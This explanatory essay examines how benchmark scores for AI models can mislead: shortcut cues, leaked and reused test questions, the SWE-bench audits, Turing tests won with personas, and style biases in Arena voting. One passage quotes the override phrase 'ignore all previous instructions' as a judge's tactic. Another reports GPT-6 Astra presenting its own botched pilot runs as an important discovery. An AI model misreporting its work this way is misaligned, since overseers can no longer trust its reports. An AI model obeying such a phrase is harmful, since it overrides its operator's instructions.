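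A baseline can also fail to find shortcuts because it is weak. On one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, which tests what pronouns refer to, the hypothesis-only model and the best system that read both sentences each scored 50%. This result could not show whether the dataset contained clues that a better model might find.

### Changing what should matter

Testers can also leave the cue in place and change the correct answer. Pfungst did this when he stayed bent forward until Hans had tapped 14. A system that follows the cue will give the old answer, which is now wrong.

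Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote the premises of 600 inference questions that simple models had answered using artifacts or other shallow patterns. In one original question, the premise is that a girl walks an ox through a lush green field and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert, so the correct label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis true.

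They then tested RoBERTa, which they had trained on the original data with all its artifacts. On the half of the 600 questions that came from SNLI, RoBERTa scored 76–90% for five of the six possible label changes. A model that only counted words in both sentences scored 16%. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise, although it could have done fairly well without it. The exception was the change from neutral to entailment, where it scored 42%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The old cues may have been too strong there, or those questions may have been harder.

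Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful baseline is a reason to suspect shortcuts but doesn't prove that a model uses them, just as a student who practises on questions with giveaway clues may still learn the subject. A broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models still rely on the clues when given the full question, depending on the task and the data.

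A contrast set is a group of questions that differ in some small but decisive way. Testers can give credit only when a system gets the whole group right, which is much harder to do by accident. A system that guesses between two answers gets 50% of single questions right but only 25% of pairs. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* describes a study that scored language models this way on the twin sentences left in WinoGrande. The models had scored close to the human level on single sentences, but they did much worse than people when they had to get both twins right.

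Testers can also use contrasting questions to detect a particular shortcut. In 2019, R. Thomas McCoy and others published HANS, a set of inference questions in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge," so a system that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will get this question wrong.

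*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test in which each question gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two unstated assumptions connects them. Niven and Kao were surprised that BERT scored 77%, only three points below untrained people. They traced all of its success to statistical cues, and built an altered version of the test on which every model scored no better than chance.

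A system could get a score like that by relying on a single word, just as it could get 78% on the imaginary 100-question test by picking the longer answer. Suppose it picks whichever assumption contains "not", and guesses when both or neither do. Testers then add a second version of every question, with the claim reversed so that the other assumption becomes correct. The word "not" stays in the same place, so picking the assumption that contains it is right in one version and wrong in the other, and the system's score falls to about 50%.

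### Changing what should not matter

Testers can also change a question in ways that don't affect the correct answer, such as rewording it, reordering its options or adding an irrelevant sentence. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added simple misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test. Gururangan and colleagues report that the scores of the best systems dropped drastically. With arithmetic problems, testers can instead change the numbers, which changes the answer but not the steps for finding it.

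Such changes are easy to make, but a lower score can have causes other than shortcuts. The new wording may be clumsy, or the additional sentence may make the question harder for everyone. Gevers and colleagues had this problem when they reworded WinoGrande, because the new sentences also required a new way of scoring. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* compares models on several versions of each question, but describes the drop from one version to another as only suggestive. It relies instead on removing the image while keeping the question's wording the same.

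Testers can also give the altered questions to people to check whether the changes made them harder. If a model drops from 90% to 75% while people drop from 95% to 93%, added difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the model's loss. If people also drop by 15 points, the experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts. Pfungst used an even better control when he tested Hans in blinders both with and without a view of the questioner, which changed the cue but not the inconvenience of the blinders.

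### Reading the explanation

Unlike Hans, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs of a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 explanations that three models had written while answering ARC questions from the options alone. Some were shallow, such as one model's choice of 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to reconstruct the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

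A model's explanation can also be made up. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images without providing the images, and on average the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. The text-only model that beat the radiologists also wrote plausible accounts of X-rays it had never received. An explanation that mentions a shadow on the lung is therefore not evidence that the model used the X-ray.

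Balepur and colleagues found that the explanations generally agreed with the answers and mentioned clues the researchers had planted, but they treat the explanations only as soft evidence. An explanation is more useful when it suggests an experiment. One question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, explaining that it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer but did belong in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle.

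## How much do leaked and reused questions inflate scores?

The models that explained their answers to science questions may have been trained on some of those questions. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without using the intended ability or a clue in the wording.

Old questions can inflate scores through contamination or reuse. Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data, where the model can memorise them. Reuse means that developers try many versions of a system on the same test and keep whatever scores well, which gradually fits the system to those particular questions. Reuse can inflate scores even if none of the questions are in the training data.

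### What repeated testing can do

Suppose a test has *n* questions. A system's true accuracy is the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions, and its score on the test will usually be close to that. But if developers test *k* systems, some will score above their true accuracy by luck, and the luckiest may top the leaderboard.

If the developers choose all *k* systems before seeing any scores, the damage is small. A standard result in probability theory, Hoeffding's inequality, says that the chance of one score missing the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). The chance that at least one of *k* scores misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. It follows that the worst error grows roughly as the square root of (log *k*)/*n*. For 1,000 systems and 10,000 questions, this is

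√(ln 1,000 / 10,000) = √(6.9 / 10,000) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

Even a million systems would raise the figure only to 3.7 points.

Developers don't work like that, though. They look at a score, change something and test again, so each new system depends on what the test revealed about earlier ones. With systems chosen adaptively in this way, the worst error can grow as the square root of *k*/*n*:

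√(1,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.32, or 32 percentage points.

Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how fast the error can grow, not its exact size. In an extreme example of an adaptive strategy, someone who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions by submitting 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores about 50%. The test-taker keeps the sheets that scored above 50% and reverses every answer on the others, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%. The final submission answers each question the way most of these sheets do.

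Each sheet is only about 0.4 points better than chance, but the vote combines a thousand of these advantages, so the final submission scores about 60%. On new questions it would score 50%. Choosing the best of the random sheets would have given only about 51.6%. With 4,000 sheets instead of 1,000, the vote would reach about 69%.

Serious developers usually have some reason to expect a change to help, unlike someone submitting random answers. The formulas can't predict how much harm the developers' milder kind of adaptation does. Measuring it requires testing the same systems on new questions.

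### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a benchmark in which systems name the objects in photographs. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet so clearly that it began a "deep learning revolution", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Researchers then spent years tuning systems against the same images, which made ImageNet a good place to check whether reuse inflates scores.

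Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that had produced the ImageNet test. They collected 10,000 new test images from the photo site Flickr, choosing pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals and having online workers check them using the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, with two graduate students on the team replacing the original labellers.

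Every system did worse on the new images. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| System | Original images | New images | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet (the 2012 network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

The drops of 11 to 14 points were as large as the gains from about five years of progress, but the systems' ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, scores dropped by 3 to 15 points, and the ranking again stayed much the same.

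Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drops. Chance in which new images were drawn could not account for them, because with 10,000 images it typically moves a score by no more than a point. They also found evidence against the usual suspect, reuse of the old images. Reuse should have hurt the newest systems most, since they came from the most rounds of tuning on those images, but they lost the least. Each additional point on the original ImageNet test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7.

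The comparison looks less flattering when measured by error rate. The best CIFAR-10 system's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a much weaker system's slightly less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. But the best system was still far more accurate on images that nobody had tuned it for, so reuse alone could not have produced its lead.

That left the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. When the team built a test from only the easiest of its candidate images, the systems regained almost exactly their original scores. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason the team might have chosen harder images without noticing. The team had matched new images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed the named object. A handful of workers gives only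 a rough estimate of that share, so some poor pictures get high marks by luck and enter the test. This is the regressional Goodhart effect applied to photographs instead of systems.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the selection frequencies and corrected for the bias, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. Even if reuse caused all of the remainder, a decade of competition on ImageNet inflated scores far less than it could have in the worst case.

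### What leaked questions add

Contamination can do more damage, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need many small advantages. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and would get a share *p* of the questions right without them, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*.

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a fifth of the answers will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. The same leak adds only one point to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95%. How much a leak inflates a score therefore depends on how much of the test the model has memorised and how accurate it would be without the leak.

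The best-known attempt to measure the effect tested a range of models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on GSM1k, a new set built for comparison. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The drop appeared in almost every size and version of several model families, but the leading models of the time showed little or none.

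A model that had memorised GSM8K should give its text unusually high probability, so the researchers compared the probability each model gave to GSM8K's problems with how far its score fell on GSM1k. Models that gave the problems higher probability tended to have larger drops. The researchers took this as evidence that contamination was one cause of the drops, though not necessarily the only one. They also found strong signs that many models could reason about mathematics in general, including models from the families with the largest drops, so in this case contamination had exaggerated a real ability.

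Other methods produce larger numbers that are harder to interpret. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the questions that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32–62.5%. But the two groups contained different questions, and an exercise that appears in many versions across the web may also be easier, so memorization may explain only part of the gap.

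Even a fresh test can differ in difficulty from the original, as it did with ImageNet. The research group Epoch AI had this problem when it tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game released nearly a decade ago. Models know a lot about the game from their training, so the researchers also tried its sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. However, the sequel's hardest setting is easier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and about 95% in the sequel. The result suggests that Astra's skill did not come solely from knowledge of the original, but because the games differ in difficulty, it can't show how much that knowledge helped.

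Testers used to avoid contamination by writing questions after a model's training ended. That no longer works for models that can search the web while they take a test. Reiter describes a 2025 study by Han and others in which some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted some of the test data. Agents with tools beyond a search engine have more ways to copy answers during a run.

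### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Leaked answers and faulty marking can also distort the same score in opposite directions, as happened with SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of real software repairs. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the project's code from before the repair, and must change the code to fix the problem. The changed code must then pass all the hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

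The projects' own developers had written the tests to check one particular repair. In one task, the reported problem was that a setting called "copy" was being ignored. To pass, a model had to produce a warning message with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to reject it, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then selected 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

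GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 33.2% on the new version and 16% on the original. The selected tasks were easier overall, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which supports OpenAI's view that the original had underestimated models. OpenAI warned at the time that the training data of models trained on internet text probably included some of the tasks, because all of them came from public code.

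SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. Over six months, the highest score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI began to wonder whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of its audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

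- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task did not specify. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because o3, a strong model, had trouble with them. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 may contain more, but probably at a lower rate, since o3 could solve them.

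Faults of this kind lower the score of a model that repairs the software correctly without having seen the answer. A model that has memorized the original repair can still pass, because it can reproduce the function name the tests expect. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score.

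In one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the web framework involved. This is limited evidence of a leaked test, because a programmer who had read Django's release notes would know the same thing, and such knowledge is useful in real work.

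OpenAI's other experiment provides better evidence. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 knew the answers and could change its approach between turns, while other models judged what it had extracted and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its repair when given little more than the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce either the original repair or exact details of the description.

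The experiment shows that at least some of the benchmark was in all three models' training data. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, or how far each model's score would fall without those tasks. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the test increasingly reflected exposure to the answers and no longer reflected meaningful progress. The first claim is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't establish how much of the six-point rise came from memory rather than skill.

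The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring the test, since a leaked test can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. But OpenAI's examples included its own model, and other companies have seen the same problem. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic acknowledged, in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, that its memorisation checks had flagged some SWE-bench tasks.

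OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks were meant to be longer and more realistic. OpenAI had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. But over eight months, the leading score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents combined with a researcher's review identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

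These figures imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes may have come from memory. But OpenAI also found tests that checked too little to catch incomplete repairs, and a capable model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. The total score is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

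### Moritz Hardt's defence of rankings

Neither coding benchmark gave an accurate absolute score, but many people who consult a leaderboard mainly want to know which system is better. Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist whose 2025 book describes how benchmarks became machine learning's usual method, argues that rankings can be sound even when absolute scores are not. Quanta Magazine quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and says he has studied both what went wrong with them and why they have driven progress anyway.

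ImageNet is the strongest case for this view. The best system in 2019 recognised 83% of the photographs in the original test set, but its accuracy was about 11 points lower on the new images. PNASNet still ranked above AlexNet on both sets, so either ranking would have led to the right choice between them.

A ranking stays correct only if the distortion affects the competing systems in much the same way. If two models with true accuracies of 60% and 70% have both memorised a fifth of the answers, they score 68% and 76%, so the gap narrows but the better model still leads. If only the weaker model has memorised answers, it draws level when it has memorised a quarter of them and leads if it has memorised more.

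Developers of language models choose their own training data and seldom disclose all of it, whereas ImageNet competitors usually trained on the same images. Language models may therefore differ widely in how much of a test they have seen. The GSM1k results suggest that they did, because some model families lost up to 8% on the new problems while the leading models lost almost nothing. A GSM8K ranking would have made those families look better than they were relative to the leading models.

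The gaps also have to be larger than chance would produce. Even on ImageNet, the fourth-place system moved up to first, but it had started only 0.4 points behind. On a test of 500 tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, chance typically moves a score of 80% by nearly two points in either direction. A one-point lead there is weak evidence that a model is better, even if no answers have leaked.

Finally, the ranking has to be based on the kind of work the buyer needs done. Recht and colleagues tested whether the order held on new photographs from the same source. They did not test whether the best system at naming objects in Flickr pictures would also be the best at a different task, for example reading X-rays. Hardt's defence is much weaker when buyers use a ranking from one task to choose a system for another.

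### High scores and real work

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places on the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

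An earlier round in October shows how demanding that standard is. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee, but only one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch graded the results by the criteria it would apply to an employee's work, and 100% meant it could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

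*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this result as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted the work.

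These results are compatible with Hardt's argument, which is about which system is better. Epoch was testing whether any system was good enough for a job, and the model at the top of a ranking may still fall short. The results also don't show that any model had seen leaked questions. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Training for the test is one, but benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to mark, and their makers often design them to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people.

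Combining benchmarks into one index can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. A company choosing a model for programming by the overall index would have picked the wrong one, even if none of the underlying scores were contaminated.

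GPT-6.2 Astra was similarly uneven on another test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance, law and biology. The model came first overall, although they considered it bad at software engineering.

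## What do human voters and AI judges reward?

Epoch's staff could grade models by hand because they set only a few tasks. Larger tests of open-ended answers usually rely on members of the public, or on another AI model, to choose the better of two answers. These tests have no answer key to leak, but anything that sways the judges raises the score, including a program's manner, which had already swayed the Loebner judges.

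### A Turing test that language models passed

In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the results of a Turing test that restored the pairing of a person with a program, which the Loebner committee had dropped. Each judge exchanged typed messages with both at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), covers 1,023 games, each limited to five minutes. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judge and as hidden person. Judges could ask anything, but a typical conversation had only eight messages.

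The main contestants were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In some games, Jones and Bergen told the model only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, along with background such as recent news. In others, they also told it to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as a check, because judges who couldn't spot it would probably be guessing.

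Some critics thought five-minute games were too short, so Jones and Bergen later ran another 396 games that lasted 15 minutes. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human.

| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
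| Llama with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Judges who compared persona-prompted GPT-4.5 with a real person chose the program as the human more often than the 50% expected from guessing. This is a much stronger result than Eugene Goostman's in 2014.

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks about sonnets and chess. These judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict were writing style, such as a typo (27%), and the flow of the conversation (23%).

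Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. They did best when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a known way of derailing language models, such as "ignore all previous instructions". The Loebner rules had banned such tactics in 1991. Few judges tried them in these games, though, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics worked or whether the judges who used them were better at the game.

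Judges were also unusually accurate when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something. Modern models have to hide some of their knowledge to pass as human, unlike early programs, which had to hide how little they knew. Some judges mistook ELIZA for a human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

### Is the persona a trick?

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without improving its knowledge or reasoning. It also excused short or vague answers, much as Goostman's age and nationality excused his mistakes.

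Jones and Bergen argue that the models still passed. They point out that every program follows instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to the use of a prompt in itself. They also argue that a program in this test must seem more human than half of the real people it meets, so superficial tricks alone could not make it win, though superficial faults might make it lose.

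That argument is weaker because it depends on what the judges compare. If they choose by slang and typos, a program can beat most people by being better at those. The hidden people weren't told to play a character, and Jones and Bergen accept that these people might have done as well as the model if they had been told to.

Whether the persona counts as a trick depends on what someone wants to conclude from the test. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a program seems, not how intelligent it is, and a convincing manner is part of seeming human. For anyone who treats a pass as evidence of intelligence, the persona is an incidental feature that added 37 percentage points.

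The models' failure without the persona did reveal a limitation. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

A newer model managed this in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026). The researchers described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the imitator's instructions. Its prompt described an ordinary young Finn who sometimes leaves sentences incomplete, forgets details, jokes or gives evasive answers. The researchers also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. In 36 games in Finnish, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges were too unsure to count. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be about 60%,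 but they clearly could not spot the model reliably.

The Finnish judges relied heavily on language, and it misled them. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 judgments, and only two of those were correct.

The persona can fool AI judges too. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave several models 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and asked which conversation in each pair was with a person. The figures for human judges come from the original games.

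| Judge | Correct when the program had no persona | Correct when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, chose correctly in 89% of all pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. The models had therefore fooled readers without matching the statistics of human writing. However, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which both language models identified correctly every time.

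Models have failed other Turing tests. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and Bartneck, 2025), which set no time limit, only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) criticised Jones and Bergen for having people switch between roles and for paying no bonus for correct verdicts. It compared a simple test, with one two-minute chat, to a stricter one, with two simultaneous five-minute chats, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus. Judges' accuracy against a model with a persona was 44% in the simple test and 71% in the stricter one.

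These results show that the design of the test matters, but they don't show that GPT-4.5 would have failed. Rahimov and colleagues used a tiny model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 41 people in one test and 31 in the other. GPT-4 is also older and weaker than GPT-4.5. The 15-minute games make it less likely that the models passed only because judges ran out of time, but nobody has yet reported a test of well-paid experts against the best current models.

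### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now called Arena, collects human votes on models' answers. A visitor types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a famous one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that the resulting leaderboard influenced billions of dollars of investment.

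Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It first used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, which adjust both players' ratings after every game. But the result depended on the order in which the votes arrived, so Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. If model A's rating is *d* points above model B's, the model predicts that A will win a vote with probability

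1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 0 means winning half.

Suppose that A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, and B beats C in 60 out of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points. A would then be about 140 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. But suppose voters compare A with C as well, and A wins only 60 of those 100 votes. No ratings fit all three results exactly, so the fitting procedure finds the ones that make the recorded votes most probable:

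| Pair | Actual votes for the first model | Fitted gap | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 of 100 | 47 points | 57 |
| B and C | 60 of 100 | 47 points | 57 |
| A and C | 60 of 100 | 94 points | 63 |

The ratings summarise which answers people preferred. Nobody checks whether those answers were correct, and a visitor who asks because they don't know the answer may be unable to tell.

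### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain why some small models ranked surprisingly high. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* adds style to the rating calculation. The original calculation predicts each vote only from the difference between the two models' ratings. The new one also uses the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. It estimates how much each difference affects votes, so the models' ratings reflect what these style differences don't explain.

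The measure of length is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their total, where tokens are pieces of words. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more when the answers are short.

Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

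*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) gives a more recent estimate for formatting, based on 137,113 votes on 116 models from the French voting site compar:IA. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. If the two answers were otherwise equal, the one with more bold text would win 54% of votes (1.19/2.19) instead of 50%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points.

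The correction barely changed the French ranking as a whole. Ratings with and without it had a correlation of 0.985, although 75% of the models moved by a statistically significant amount. Either ranking would work for comparing a strong model with a weak one, but 30 points can easily decide the order of two closely rated models.

Tone matters too. Arena later used a language model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Scale AI's competing leaderboard also corrects for how long an answer takes to load (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

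None of these corrections can separate style from substance completely. Li and colleagues warn that a longer answer may be better because it is longer, for example when it works through a reasoning problem step by step. Correcting for length would then penalize a model for being helpful. The estimated effect of length can also vary between groups of votes. *RSI Arena* fitted the same kind of statistical model to two stages of its voting and estimated the effect at 0.17 in one and 0.39 in the other, though the margins of error overlapped. Arena's published estimate was 0.25.

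Voters may favor longer answers less when they have to think more carefully about their choices. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills through role-play, people had to judge answers by detailed criteria and justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of the time. However, most of the answers were short and differed by only a few tokens, so voters had little extra length to reward.

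### Picking the luckiest variant

Developers can also raise a rating by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose a company submits ten variants that are equally good. Chance affects each rating, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is what about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner will look about

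1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

better than it is. With 27 variants the expected gain is 20 points, and with 50 it is 22. This is the regressional Goodhart effect, and it works even if the company has improved nothing.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that companies could do this on Arena. They examined about two million votes and found that Arena let some developers test unreleased models under false names without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the three months before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked for Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

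To demonstrate the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097.

Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies agreed within their margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the higher of two scores benefits from this error.

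Arena made a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that these gains depended on how much spread the researchers chose for the simulation. Its own estimate was about 11 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the simple calculation above gives about 14 points for that case.

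Arena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The luck that helped a model get selected doesn't affect later votes, so once the model has received as many votes after its selection as before, a 15-point gain should shrink to about eight. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to label its ratings "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

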